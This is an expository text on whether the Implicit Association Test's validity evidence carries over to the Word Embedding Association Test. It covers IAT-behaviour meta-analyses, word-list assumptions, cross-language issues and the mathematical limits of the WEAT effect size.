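If the IAT measures something that affects how people treat others, its scores should correlate with their behaviour. Researchers have compared scores with how far participants sat from a Black person, how managers in Sweden treated obese job applicants, and how people voted. Three influential meta-analyses pooled the results of many such studies. Greenwald and colleagues (2009) covered topics ranging from race to consumer preferences. *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) considered only race and ethnicity. *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018) covered behaviour towards social groups of all kinds.

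| Meta-analysis | Topics | Research reports | Average correlation between IAT and behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwald and colleagues, 2009 | All | 122 | 0.27 |
| Oswald and colleagues, 2013 | Race and ethnicity | 46 | 0.14 |
| Kurdi and colleagues, 2018 | Social groups | 217 | 0.10 |

In the 2009 analysis, self-reports predicted behaviour better than the IAT overall, with an average correlation of 0.36. For relations between Black and White people, the IAT predicted behaviour better, with an average correlation of 0.24 compared with 0.12 for self-reports. Greenwald and colleagues suggested that this was because people guard their answers on sensitive subjects.

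Oswald and colleagues doubted this. Earlier reviews had found correlations of about 0.25 between self-reported prejudice and behaviour, so the questionnaires in the IAT studies may have been unusually poor. In their own analysis, the IAT predicted no better than simple self-reports, and it predicted every kind of outcome poorly except brain activity.

Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) showed in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test* that most of the gap between the two averages comes from which correlations each analysis counted. The 2009 analysis counted a correlation only if there was a reason to expect one, for example between a test of a stereotype and a judgement involving the same stereotype. Oswald's group counted correlations with any outcome that arguably measured discrimination. The 100 correlations that appear unchanged in both analyses average 0.26, while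 another 52 that met only the broader rule average 0.03. Applying the 2009 rules to Oswald's data on Black and White people raises the average from 0.15 to 0.20.

The broader rule also brought in 33 correlations between race IATs and behaviour towards White people alone, which averaged about zero. When studies compared the treatment of Black and White people, the average correlation was 0.22. This makes sense because an IAT score is relative, so it should predict differences in how people treat two groups better than how they treat one group alone. The WEAT is also relative, so the same reasoning applies when checking it against a language system's output.

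The rule of counting only expected correlations makes the test look better if researchers decided what they had expected after seeing their results, while counting every correlation penalises the test for failing to predict things that nobody thought it would. Greenwald and colleagues consider both rules justifiable, as does Fuller (2021) in *Do Implicit Racial Biases Have Significant Discriminatory Effects?* People on both sides also have interests outside academic publishing. Greenwald and Nosek are officers of Project Implicit, and three of Oswald's group consult for a company that provides services on the legal uses of prejudice research.

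Kurdi and colleagues had enough studies to examine when the correlation between IAT scores and behaviour is higher or lower. They warn against relying on any single average, because their results suggest that correlations in this field mostly range from −0.14 to 0.32. The average was 0.37 in studies that set out to examine the link with behaviour, used the standard IAT with clearly opposed attributes, and measured a closely matching difference in how people treated two groups. It was 0.02 in studies with few of these features. These averages come from only 13 and 6 results, respectively. Kurdi and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers may have made the link their focus only after finding it.

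The median sample in the individual studies was 40 people, which gives a study only a 14% chance of detecting a correlation as small as Oswald's average. After allowing for measurement error, Kurdi and colleagues found that the IAT and self-reports together gave slightly better predictions than either alone. An editorial, *Twenty Years After Implicit Association Test*, calls the IAT's added value negligible. A 2026 review, *A Systematic Review of Empirical Data from Behavior Analysis on Anti-Black Bias*, describes the test's ability to predict real-world discrimination as modest.

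An IAT can predict behaviour better when its content matches that behaviour more closely. Kurdi, Carroll and Banaji (2021), in *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes*, designed an IAT that contrasted straight and curly hair in drawings of Black women, then asked White Americans about a real legal case about hair discrimination. Scores on this test predicted support for the Black plaintiff even after controlling for two self-report scales and an ordinary race IAT.

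### How much a small correlation matters

A correlation of 0.14 accounts for about 2% of the variation in behaviour between people, and a correlation of 0.10 for 1%. The IAT's unreliability makes the observed correlation smaller than the true one. At a reliability of 0.50, a true correlation of 0.20 would appear as 0.14 even if researchers measured the behaviour perfectly.

Greenwald and colleagues argue that small effects add up when they apply to many people, or to the same person many times. Oswald's group replied in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* that all the meta-analyses show that IAT scores are not good predictors of discrimination. Comparisons with other fields can support either view. Fuller notes that the correlation between taking ibuprofen and headache relief is also 0.14, whereas tests of mental ability predict job performance with correlations of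 0.28 to 0.38.

Both sides can be right, because a test can be nearly useless for identifying who will discriminate and still detect a tendency that matters over millions of decisions. But correlations cannot show that the tendency causes the decisions.

### Changing the scores

One way to look for a causal link is to change people's scores and see whether their behaviour changes too. Patrick Forscher and colleagues reviewed such attempts in 2019 with a network meta-analysis, which compares many procedures even if no single study tested them all. They found that some procedures changed scores on implicit measures, usually slightly, but these changes did not account for changes in behaviour.

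This counts against the idea that lowering someone's IAT score will make them discriminate less. It is weaker evidence about whether a lasting change in associations would reduce discrimination, because researchers have rarely produced one. According to Greenwald and Lai, more than 90% of earlier intervention studies measured change only within a single session. In a later experiment with 6,321 people, eight brief interventions that had previously reduced implicit racial preferences had no effect that lasted beyond a few days. A procedure that shifts a score for half an hour may change how people approach the task without changing their underlying associations.

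### Personal attitudes and cultural knowledge

Many psychologists take an IAT score as a measure of the person's own attitude. One piece of evidence is that scores correlate with the attitudes people report, at about 0.30 for the race test. Another is that people can predict their own scores to some extent. Greenwald and Lai describe a 2014 study by Adam Hahn and colleagues in which participants predicted their scores on five IATs with noteworthy accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the older definition of an implicit attitude as one that people cannot detect by introspection.

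It is also unclear whether the IAT measures an implicit attitude separate from the explicit one that questionnaires measure. *The Science of Implicit Race Bias* reports that a statistical model with two related attitudes, one implicit and one explicit, fits the data better than a model with one. *The Implicit Association Test at Age 21* (2019), a critical review, argues that a model with one attitude fits as well or better.

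Michael Olson and Russell Fazio (2004) proposed that the standard IAT also measures associations that play no part in a person's own likes and dislikes. A vegetarian, for example, may associate steak with celebration and pleasure without wanting to eat it. To reduce the influence of such associations, Olson and Fazio replaced the labels "pleasant" and "unpleasant" with "I like" and "I don't like".

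Brian Nosek and Jeffrey Hansen (2008) tested whether the IAT measures people's beliefs about what others think, using more than 100,000 people and 95 topics. They asked participants what the average person, most people and their own culture thought about each topic. These answers did not predict IAT scores, but participants' own stated attitudes did. The IAT therefore does not seem to measure beliefs about others' views.

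Culture could still be the source of the associations. Nosek and Hansen themselves concluded that people acquire associations from their culture without being able to report them. The race IAT data are consistent with this. Among Black participants, 56% reported a preference for their own group, but 33% showed one on the test, compared with 71% of White participants. One explanation is that both groups have absorbed associations from the same society.

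If the IAT measures personal attitudes, it measures something the WEAT cannot, since the WEAT does not test individuals. Their results could still agree, because attitudes influence what people write, but the link between the tests would be indirect.

If IAT scores mostly reflect associations learned from a culture, the IAT and the Word Embedding Association Test are more alike. Both would measure the result of exposure to that culture, the IAT through a person's experience and the Word Embedding Association Test through a collection of text. Their results could still differ, because people also learn from what they see and from conversations that nobody writes down.

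### Salience and shortcuts

Klaus Rothermund and Dirk Wentura (2004) proposed an explanation that requires no mental link between flowers and pleasantness. Insects and unpleasant words may both be more salient (stand out more) than flowers and pleasant words. When the two salient categories share a key, participants can simplify the task by pressing that key for anything that stands out and the other key for everything else. When insects share a key with pleasant words, this shortcut fails and people slow down. Their response times would look the same as if they associated flowers with pleasantness.

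Psychologists call such shortcuts recoding. *Twenty Years After Implicit Association Test* lists recoding among the reasons why the IAT has not predicted behaviour better. One variant of the test is designed to prevent recoding by changing the pairing from trial to trial, so that participants cannot rely on a shortcut for a whole block. Greenwald and Lai report an average internal consistency of 0.69 for this variant, compared with 0.80 for the standard IAT, but the 0.69 average is based on only four results.

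Salience and association can both contribute to the same score. Salience might explain some differences between groups of participants, since people's own group may stand out less to them. Salience alone less easily explains why a hair-texture test would predict opinions about a discrimination case.

A WEAT has no response keys, so nobody can simplify the task by recoding it. If recoding caused most of the IAT effect, the two tests would have produced similar results for different reasons. Their agreement would then be poor evidence that either test is valid, unless salience also affected how people write about the categories, and therefore the vectors.

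### The bias of crowds

Keith Payne, Heidi Vuletich and Kristjen Lundberg proposed another account in *The Bias of Crowds* (2017) to explain why implicit biases are widespread and robust on average when individual scores are unstable over a few weeks. They argued that a score mainly reflects which ideas come to mind easily at that moment, which depends on the person's situation. One person's score therefore fluctuates as situations change. Averaging the scores of many people in the same place cancels these fluctuations and leaves the influence of whatever their situations have in common, much as the average of many poor guesses at an ox's weight can be very accurate.

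Some regional data fit this account. Greenwald and Lai note that White residents' average scores in each US state were highly stable over ten years. In 2019 Payne, Vuletich and Jazmin Brown-Iannuzzi compared average scores with the proportion of the population enslaved in 1860. According to the slides *Implicit bias reflects systemic racism*, the correlation was 0.37 across counties and 0.64 across states. Present-day poverty, segregation and low social mobility partly explained the link.

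Connor and Evers (2020) disagreed in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)*, arguing that implicit bias is a property of individuals that the tests measure with a lot of error. Averaging removes the error, so group results look orderly even though individual results do not. They used real and simulated data to show that this could account for each of the puzzles.

Suppose that the state where people live explains only 2% of the variation in their scores, and that differences between states never change. A researcher averages the scores of 1,000 people in each state, then repeats this with a different 1,000 people ten years later. The two sets of state averages will have a correlation of about 0.95, whether the remaining 98% of the variation comes from lasting differences between people or from momentary fluctuations. Stable averages are therefore compatible with both accounts. So is the finding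 that the correlation with slavery is higher across states than across counties, because averages of larger groups contain less noise.

The test–retest figure of 0.50 is more informative because it suggests that some differences between people last. Several commentators objected that Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg had given too little weight to such evidence. But people usually live in much the same surroundings between the two tests, which could explain part of the stability. Greenwald and Lai add that the model's proponents had not yet found a way to identify which features of a situation produce the effects.

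Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021) replied in *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*. They say a biased result could be evidence of a biased person, a biased environment, or both. Galvan and Payne (2024) develop the environmental interpretation in *Implicit Bias as a Cognitive Manifestation of Systemic Racism*. *The Science of Implicit Race Bias* presents links between regional IAT averages and racial disparities as evidence that the test is valid. Such links support using averages to describe regions, but they do not show that the people with the highest scores in a region are the ones who discriminate.

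Of all these accounts, the bias of crowds makes the IAT most like the WEAT. A regional average combines many people's scores, much as an embedding combines many people's writing. But researchers know where the people who took the IAT live, whereas a general web collection mixes writers from many places and years. Researchers who use the WEAT to measure a particular place or period, as some regional comparisons do, first have to find enough text from that place or period.

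## Which assumptions about words and categories carry over

Psychologists wrote the IAT's word lists for people who read instructions, know the categories and understand the language of the test. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan used the same lists on an embedding, which contains only a vector for each word. A WEAT could therefore measure something different from an IAT with the same words, even if the IAT measured people's associations perfectly.

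*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) reviews studies that give human psychological tests to large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Lin argues that validity belongs to a particular interpretation of a test's scores, not to the test itself, so a scale that works for humans may not work for a model. The WEAT is an even greater change, since it replaces the human respondent with a table of numbers.

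### Category labels

During an IAT, the category names stay on the screen. A participant who sees *violet* under the heading "flowers" sorts it as a flower and can ignore the word's colour sense. A WEAT has no headings, so the colour sense still affects the vector of *violet* when the word is on a list of flowers.

The WEAT effect size does not depend on how the categories are labeled. For the test of mental and physical disease, Caliskan and colleagues call the attribute categories "temporary" and "permanent" in their main table, but in the supplement they describe the same lists as measuring uncontrollability and controllability. In an IAT, changing the labels in this way would change the task, and people might respond differently.

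How much this matters depends on whether people taking an IAT respond to the category label or to the individual words. De Houwer (2001) tried to separate the two in *A Structural and Process Analysis of the Implicit Association Test*. Twenty-eight British students sorted the names of British and foreign people along with positive and negative adjectives. Each nationality included three people the students would probably like and three they would probably dislike. If the students were responding to the individuals, the name of a disliked British person should have slowed them down when British names shared a key with positive words.

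The students took 740 milliseconds on average to sort a name when British names shared a key with positive words, and 862 milliseconds when foreign names did. Whether they liked the person named made no reliable difference. The name of a British mass murderer prompted the positive response, while Einstein's prompted the negative one.

But the individual words can also affect responses, not just the category labels. In a second experiment, De Houwer used "person" and "animal", two categories that people like about equally. Participants responded 81 milliseconds faster on average when a word's own positive or negative meaning matched the evaluation assigned to its key. For example, they sorted *friend* faster than *liar* when words for people shared a key with positive words, and the reverse when they shared a key with negative words.

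*Changing the affective valence of the stimulus items influences the IAT* (Govan and Williams, 2004) filled a whole category with only pleasant or only unpleasant words instead of mixing the two. Eighty psychology students in Australia each took one ordinary IAT and one with unusual items. The unusual flowers included *nettles* and *poison ivy*, and the unusual insects included *butterfly* and *firefly*. In the unusual race test, disliked White people such as Adolf Hitler appeared alongside Black celebrities such as Michael Jordan.

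| Items | Flowers or White people with pleasant (ms) | Insects or Black people with pleasant (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flowers and insects | 687 | 995 |
| Unpleasant flowers, pleasant insects | 871 | 795 |
| Ordinary White and Black first names | 734 | 977 |
| Disliked White people, admired Black people | 865 | 874 |

With the unusual items, the preference for flowers became a preference for insects, though a smaller one, and the preference for White people disappeared. Mitchell, Nosek and Banaji had found a similar result with famous people in 2003. Their race IAT had an effect size of 1.68 with liked White and disliked Black people, but 0.23 with disliked White and liked Black people, as Bluemke and Friese report in *Do features of stimuli influence IAT effects?* (2006).

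Govan and Williams suspected that the items had changed what participants took the labels to mean, so they gave another 67 students an IAT with either nice animals and nasty plants or nasty animals and nice plants. After an unrelated task, the students took a second IAT in which the only target items were the words *animal* and *plant*. For students who had seen nice animals, "animal" had temporarily come to mean something like "nice animal". They were 75 milliseconds faster when *animal* shared a key with pleasant words, while students who had seen nice plants were 104 milliseconds faster when *plant* did.

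These experiments suggest that people interpret the category label in light of the items, and that this interpretation then influences how they respond to each item. A WEAT with static embeddings has no such interaction. Replacing *tulip* with *nettles* changes one word's contribution to the average but doesn't change the other words' vectors. Both tests might give a lower score for a list of nasty flowers, but for different reasons.

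In text, the name of a category can have different associations from the examples of that category. Wang, Xue and Greenwald (2019), in *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?*, compared sentences that name a group with sentences that contain typical first names from that group. Each sentence also contained a pleasant or unpleasant word, and software classified its overall tone as positive, neutral or negative. In English Wikipedia, the sentences that named the groups were more favourable to African Americans, while the sentences with first names were more favourable to European Americans.

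Wang and colleagues interpret the first result as explicit bias and the second as implicit bias, and argue that the WEAT mixes the two. This interpretation is open to doubt because a writer who praises someone called Tyrone is expressing an opinion just as openly as one who praises African Americans. Articles about a group may also cover different subjects from articles about individuals. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a WEAT with first names measures associations with the group.

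### Names as stand-ins for groups

The name *Brad* represents European Americans in three of the ten original WEATs and young people in a fourth. In an IAT, the label indicates whether Brad's race or his age is relevant, but in the WEAT *Brad* has the same vector in all four tests, and it may reflect his race, age, sex and social class together. The contrasting names for old people include *Ethel* and *Mortimer*. If these names appear mostly in family histories and old novels, their vectors will reflect those kinds of writing as well as attitudes to old age.

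Class can be especially hard to separate from group membership. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, built a Spanish WEAT for bias against migrants. Because class correlates closely with migrant status, they took the names from a study in which people had ranked first names as upper or lower class. An association between these names and unpleasant words could therefore reflect attitudes to migrants, to poorer people or to both.

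The embedding test left out more than a third of the names in the original race IAT. The 1998 lists had 50 names for each group, but Caliskan and colleagues found that 18 of the African American names were too rare in the Common Crawl text to have vectors in the GloVe embedding. They removed these names, along with 18 European American names chosen at random to keep the lists equal.

The remaining lists are equal in length, but the European American names are a random selection from the original list, while the African American names are the more common ones. The WEAT cannot show whether the rare names had stronger associations than the others, weaker ones or about the same.

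Rare names cause a different problem in an IAT. In the 2021 guidelines, Greenwald and colleagues recommend items that participants can sort easily, even if the items are not very familiar. A student who has never met anyone called Tashika may still recognise the name as African American. If participants do not recognise one category's items at all, they sort them slowly and can wrongly appear to dislike the category. An embedding instead needs enough examples of the name in use to produce an informative vector.

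Common names can be misleading too. The list of African American names from the hiring study includes *Kenya*. An IAT participant would read it as a first name because of the heading, but on the web and in the news it usually refers to the country. In GloVe, capital letters help distinguish the name *Amber* from the material, but *Kenya* is capitalized either way.

### Attribute words and topics

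In an IAT, words like *jail* and *poverty* serve only as examples of unpleasant things. Within broad limits, the choice of such words seems to matter little. *The good and the bad* reports tests of 64 positive and negative words in 13 IATs with more than 60,000 participants. Measurement quality was similar across the words, and the IATs worked satisfactorily even when the category labels were the only items.

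The choice matters more when an attribute word is also linked to one of the target groups. Bluemke and Friese call this a cross-category association. Their example is the word *poor* in a race IAT. A participant who knows the stereotype that Black people are poor may find the word easier to sort when "unpleasant" and "Black" share a key. The response would then be faster because of a belief about poverty as well as a general dislike.

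Steffens and Plewe tested this idea in 2001 with two gender IATs that used the same male and female names. In one, the pleasant words fitted stereotypes of women, such as *beautiful*, and the unpleasant words fitted stereotypes of men, such as *brutal*. In the other, the pleasant words included *logical* and the unpleasant ones *hysterical*. Both tests showed a preference for women, but it was stronger in the first.

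Bluemke and Friese extended the method to attitudes towards East and West Germany. They tested 484 West German internet users with seven versions of an IAT. One version used neutral place names such as *Bavaria* and adjectives unrelated to either region. Others used attribute words that favoured the West, such as *successful* for positive and *xenophobic* for negative, or words that favoured the East, such as *sociable* for positive and *impersonal* for negative. The researchers also varied the target words, for example by representing the East with the *Stasi*, its secret police, or with the *Baltic Sea*. Across two experiments, the words' associations strengthened or weakened the IAT effect, depending on the direction and strength of those associations.

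The WEAT is more exposed to this problem because it has no instruction to treat *jail* merely as unpleasant. The unpleasant list in the first race test includes *murder*, *assault*, *jail*, *kill* and *poverty*, and the pleasant list includes *diploma*, *diamond* and *vacation*. If news sites mention people with African American names more often in crime reports, the vectors for those names will be closer to the vector for *jail*, whatever the reporters feel about the people. This would still be a bias in the text, possibly a harmful one, but different from an attitude.

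In the original results, the effect size for the names from the hiring study was lower with the shorter attribute lists, especially in the news embedding. Those lists had words like *joy* and *awful* but nothing about crime or poverty, so the crime and poverty words in the longer lists may have added to the effect. But the difference in length, eight words per list instead of 25, could also have changed the result.

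The topic of a text can also explain harmless results. A factual account of a shooting is likely to contain both *gun* and *kill*, even if the writer likes guns. The musical instruments and weapons test might therefore give a large effect even in text by people who like weapons.

The word lists in the disease test also differ grammatically. All six words for mental disease are adjectives, such as *sad*, *gloomy* and *depressed*, while five of the six for physical disease are nouns, such as *influenza* and *virus*. The "temporary" words are all adjectives too, but the "permanent" list includes the adverbs *always* and *forever*. Because words of the same grammatical type fit into similar places in a sentence, the difference could bring the mental disease words closer to the "temporary" words.

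The words' meanings could also push the result in the same direction. In ordinary writing, *sad* and *gloomy* usually describe moods, which pass, while *chronic* belongs to the same medical vocabulary as *illness* and *disease*. An IAT participant who sees *sad* under a heading for mental illness has a reason to think of it as a symptom. The WEAT has no such heading, so its result may be weak evidence of beliefs about mental illness.

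### Contrasts between two groups

Because both tests are relative, their results are easy to misdescribe. In a blog post about the WEAT paper, Bryson warns that "people find flowers more pleasant than insects" is not quite a correct description of the IAT's result, because one part of the test cannot be interpreted on its own. The format is also awkward when there are more than two groups. Bluemke and Friese (2008) point out that a full picture of attitudes in a country with several ethnic groups requires many pairwise comparisons. Psychologists have developed other tasks to avoid this, including the Go/No-Go Association Task and the Extrinsic Affective Simon Task.

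The WEAT has an advantage here because researchers can calculate each group's mean association score separately. In the earlier invented example, the flowers had a mean of 0.08 and the insects a mean of −0.04. A score of zero means only that a word is equally close, on average, to the two attribute lists. That does not make zero neutral, so the opposite signs do not show that flowers are pleasant in the embedding and insects unpleasant.

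Suppose the pleasant words come from everyday writing and the unpleasant ones from news and medicine. Most household nouns might then lie closer to the pleasant words, and even *bucket* might score 0.05. Against that baseline, the flowers would be only slightly pleasant. A researcher could check for this offset by scoring words that people consider neutral, but the WEAT effect size does not include this check.

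Researchers also disagree about whether an IAT score of zero means no preference. According to the 2021 guidelines, Blanton and colleagues argued in 2015 that the point of no racial preference lies about half a standard deviation above zero. If so, the usual scoring overestimates the proportion of people with an implicit preference for White people by about 30%. Greenwald and colleagues defend treating zero as no preference, citing the meta-analysis of 36 studies mentioned earlier. The meta-analysis relies on correlations across people, so its method could not provide comparable evidence for the WEAT.

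WEAT effect sizes also do not add up across several groups. If groups P, Q and R have mean association scores of 0.09, 0.05 and 0.02, the gap between P and R is the sum of the gaps between P and Q and between Q and R. The effect sizes do not sum in this way, because each comparison divides by its own standard deviation. P can even have a larger effect size against Q than against R, if the scores of the words in P and Q together vary less than those in P and R.

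### Words as the units of analysis

Neither the p-value of an IAT, which concerns people, nor that of a WEAT, which concerns words, guarantees that a result will hold for new words. In Govan and Williams's IAT experiment, students preferred flowers to insects when the items were ordinary (p < 0.001), but insects to flowers when the items were unusual (p = 0.039). Both results are significant by the usual standard, yet they contradict each other as statements about flowers and insects in general, and testing more students would not have resolved the contradiction.

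The WEAT still has this problem even though it treats words as its subjects, because its permutation test only regroups words that a researcher has already chosen. Nobody drew the 25 flower names at random from all flower names, and IAT researchers deliberately look for typical examples. A small p-value therefore does not show that another list of flowers would give the same result.

The permutation test also doesn't identify which difference between the two lists accounts for a small p-value. Old people's names differ from young people's names in the ages they suggest, but also in how common they are and where they appear in print. Regrouping the names mixes all these differences together, so any of them could be responsible.

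Because a WEAT needs several words in each target set, it also can't use one of the psychologists' most useful checks. Govan and Williams could run an IAT with *animal* and *plant* as the only target items because each student responded to them many times. If a WEAT has only one target word in each set, the two scores are equally far from their average, so the effect size shows only the direction of the difference. With the sample standard deviation, it is always 1.41 or −1.41 unless the scores are identical.

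The words in a WEAT also depend on one another. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns about pseudoreplication, which means treating related observations as independent. The vectors for the 64 names in the first race test all come from the same embedding, trained on the same text, so one widely copied website could affect many of them at once. The responses of 32 people who take an IAT separately are much more independent, even if those people grew up in the same culture.

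### Whose associations

IAT researchers know who took the test, so they can compare groups. In 1998, Greenwald and colleagues gave Korean Americans and Japanese Americans a test with Korean and Japanese names. Each group found it easier to pair its own names with pleasant words. Bryson suggests that people find it pleasant to be among their own group and familiar things.

Caliskan and colleagues could not look for the same effect because, as Bryson explains, they could not tell which parts of the web Korean Americans or Japanese Americans had written. A WEAT with these names would still have produced a score, but its sign could have depended on which group had written more of the text, or on what everyone else had written about both. If both groups had written equal amounts, strong preferences in opposite directions might largely have cancelled out.

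The ten published tests partly avoid the difficulty because they concern attitudes that are common across society, so this selection favours the comparison with the IAT. Almost everyone prefers flowers to insects, so success with that test is weak evidence that the method would work for attitudes that differ between groups.

Caliskan and colleagues suggest training embeddings on large collections of text by members of different groups, and using old texts to study people who are no longer alive. Both proposals would give the WEAT a better-defined population, but the associations in people's published writing would still differ from the ones they hold. Psychologists use fast sorting partly to limit people's control over their answers, whereas most authors have time to reconsider a sentence before anyone sees it.

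Text from different communities can also differ in subject matter. Wang and colleagues compared English and Chinese versions of Wikipedia with posts from Twitter and the Chinese network Weibo. In the Chinese collections, sentences naming China or America favoured one country, while sentences with examples favoured the other. The English collections did not show this reversal. For African Americans and European Americans, a reversal of this kind occurred only in English. These differences may come from the writers' attitudes, but also from which people and events each community writes about.

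### Other languages

In 2019 Lauscher and Glavaš published XWEAT, a translation of the WEAT lists into six other languages. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found two problems with the Spanish version when they tried to use it.

Some of the translated items did not suit Spanish speakers. *Amy* remained on the list of female names, but it is uncommon in Spanish and has upper-class connotations that were not intended in the original test. *Firearm* was translated as *arma de fuego*, which is correct but not the usual way to refer to a weapon. It is also three words, so an embedding with one vector per word has no entry for it.

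The other problem was grammatical gender. Spanish nouns are either masculine or feminine, even when they refer to things, and most of the abstract nouns for both science and the arts are feminine, such as *ciencia* (science), *geometría* (geometry), *escultura* (sculpture) and *novela* (novel). Like *mujer* (woman), these nouns appear with articles such as *la* and with feminine forms of adjectives. These shared grammatical contexts bring their vectors closer to those of words like *mujer*.

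If both target lists were entirely feminine, much of this effect would cancel out when the WEAT subtracts one list's associations from the other's. But if the mathematics list contains even a few masculine words, such as *cálculo* (calculus), the score could make mathematics look more male than the arts simply because more of its words are masculine. A Spanish speaker taking an IAT would also know the gender of each noun, but the IAT at least measures response speed, which does not come directly from the grammar of written sentences.

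Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues rebuilt the lists to balance grammatical gender, often replacing a noun with both forms of a related adjective, such as *científico* and *científica* (scientific). They also balanced the pleasant and unpleasant words. This removes an obvious source of error but changes the test, because an adjective appears alongside different words from the noun it replaces. Spanish and English scores are therefore not on a common scale, even if both tests have the same name.

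### Published lists and the evidence they need

The main argument for using published word lists, despite these problems, is that they prevent cherry-picking. A researcher who writes new lists for embeddings can inspect the vectors first and choose words that produce the desired result. Caliskan and colleagues made only small changes to the lists they borrowed, such as removing names without vectors and using *short* instead of *short-term* in the word2vec version.

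Reusing the IAT's word lists guards well against one kind of error, but it does not show that the words measure the same thing in an embedding as in people. Psychologists can check IAT items by how people respond to them. For instance, in *Implicit association tests*, Hogenboom (2023) looked for items that participants sorted in under 800 milliseconds, with errors on fewer than 10% of trials. An item that meets these criteria is easy for people to recognise as a member of its category, but its vector may still mostly reflect something else.

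Lin's review sets out five kinds of evidence for the validity of a psychological measure:

- content, or whether the items cover what the test is supposed to measure
- response processes, or whether the scores come about in the expected way
- internal structure, or whether the items relate to one another as theory predicts
- relations to other variables
- the consequences of using the scores

For the WEAT, these translate into checks on each of the borrowed assumptions.

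| Assumption | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The target words represent their category | Similar scores with other members of the category and with its name |
| First names represent a racial group | A difference that remains when the names are matched for class, age and how common they are |
| Unpleasant words measure dislike | Similar scores with words unrelated to crime, money or illness |
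| A score of zero is neutral | Scores near zero for words that people rate as neutral |
| The text represents a population | Agreement with tests of the people who wrote it |
| A translated list measures the same thing | Ratings by native speakers and balanced grammatical gender |

Evidence about response processes is the hardest to translate, because an embedding does not respond to anything. The closest equivalent is to trace a score back to the passages that produced it. If a name is close to *jail* because of court reports, the score has a different meaning than if the closeness comes from insults.

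Lin also draws on a stricter theory of validity by Borsboom and colleagues (2004), which requires that the attribute exist in whatever is being measured and that changes in it cause changes in the score. Statistical associations between words exist in an embedding, and changing them changes the WEAT score, so there is a strong case that the WEAT measures them. An embedding has no likes or dislikes, so a claim about attitudes has to be about the people who wrote the training text, and it needs evidence that changes in their attitudes would change the vectors.

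Lin's workflow requires measurement invariance for direct comparisons between humans and language models. The items must relate to the underlying attribute in the same way for both, so that equal scores indicate equal amounts of it. Researchers usually test this by comparing patterns of answers across many respondents in each group. A single embedding provides only one set of vectors, so researchers cannot run this test on it. Training many embeddings would supply more sets, but researchers would still have to explain why differences between training runs are comparable to differences between people.

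How much evidence is needed also depends on the claim. In Lin's framework, using a model as a tool requires less evidence than describing the model itself in psychological terms, and claims about human thinking require the most. Caliskan and colleagues make several kinds of claims. They show that ordinary text contains recoverable associations, and they also suggest that learning a language might be enough to pass on some prejudices. Bryson writes that they have not shown that children learn prejudice this way, only that they could.

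## What the mathematics of the WEAT score shows

Some properties of the WEAT effect size (d) follow from its formula alone, so they hold for any word lists and any training text. The invented example with four target words illustrates most of them. The association scores were 0.10 for *tulip*, 0.06 for *daisy*, −0.02 for *wasp* and −0.06 for *maggot*, which gave an effect size of 1.90 with the population standard deviation. The calculations below also use the population standard deviation unless they mention the sample standard deviation.

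### Small differences and large effects

Suppose another embedding gives the same words scores ten times smaller: 0.010, 0.006, −0.002 and −0.006. The gap between the two sets' means falls from 0.12 to 0.012, but the standard deviation also falls, from 0.063 to 0.0063, so d is still 1.90. The p-value stays the same too, because the test statistic for every regrouping of the words shrinks by the same factor.

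Reporting the gap itself would preserve this information, but gaps are hard to compare between embeddings. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, show why by rewriting the association score. Scale every attribute vector to length 1, then let â be the average of the vectors in A and b̂ the average of those in B. The score becomes

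s(w, A, B) = cos(w, â − b̂) × ‖â − b̂‖

The second factor is the distance between the two averages, and it depends only on the attribute words. No target word can score above this distance, so if the average pleasant and unpleasant vectors are 0.2 apart, the highest possible score is 0.2.

Schröder and colleagues report this distance for ten language models, using 25 pairs of gendered words. The reported distances range from 0.198 to 5.206, but averages of vectors of length 1 cannot be more than 2 apart, so the highest figure must come from a different calculation. These figures are poor evidence of how much real models differ, although the algebra is sound.

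### Why the effect size cannot exceed 2

The variance of the target words' scores has two parts. Let g be the gap between the mean scores of X and Y, and let V be the average of the variances within the two sets. Because X and Y have the same number of words, each set's mean lies g/2 from the overall mean. The total variance is therefore V + g²/4, and

d = g / √(V + g²/4)

In the example, g is 0.12 and V is 0.0004, so the total variance is 0.0004 + 0.0036 = 0.0040, as before. V cannot be negative, so the denominator is always at least half the size of g, and d must lie between −2 and 2. It reaches 2 only if all the words in X have the same score and all the words in Y share a lower one. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) give the maximum of 2 in a footnote to *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, the early draft of the WEAT paper.

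The sample standard deviation is slightly larger than the population version, so it lowers the limit to 2 × √((N − 1)/N), where N is the total number of target words. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) specifies the sample version, while Schröder and colleagues use the population version in their proof of the limit.

The table gives the sample-version limit for several list lengths. The last column gives the standard deviation of d across all possible regroupings of the words, which is √(2/n) for n words in each set. This indicates how large an effect could arise from grouping the words at random.

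| Words in each target set | Highest possible d | Standard deviation of d across regroupings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 1.94 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 1.98 | 0.28 |

If the effect sizes across regroupings follow a normal curve, about one regrouping in twenty gives an effect above 0.82 when each set has eight words, and above 0.47 when each has 25. An effect of 0.8, large by convention, is therefore only borderline evidence in a test with eight words per set.

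That convention also comes from a different measure, Cohen's *d*, which divides the gap by the spread within the groups, or √V in this notation. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) calls the WEAT effect size analogous to Cohen's *d* and repeats its thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. This matters little for small effects, since a WEAT effect size of 0.8 corresponds to a Cohen's *d* of about 0.87. But in the four-word example, Cohen's *d* is 0.12 / 0.02, or 6.0, while the WEAT effect size is 1.90.

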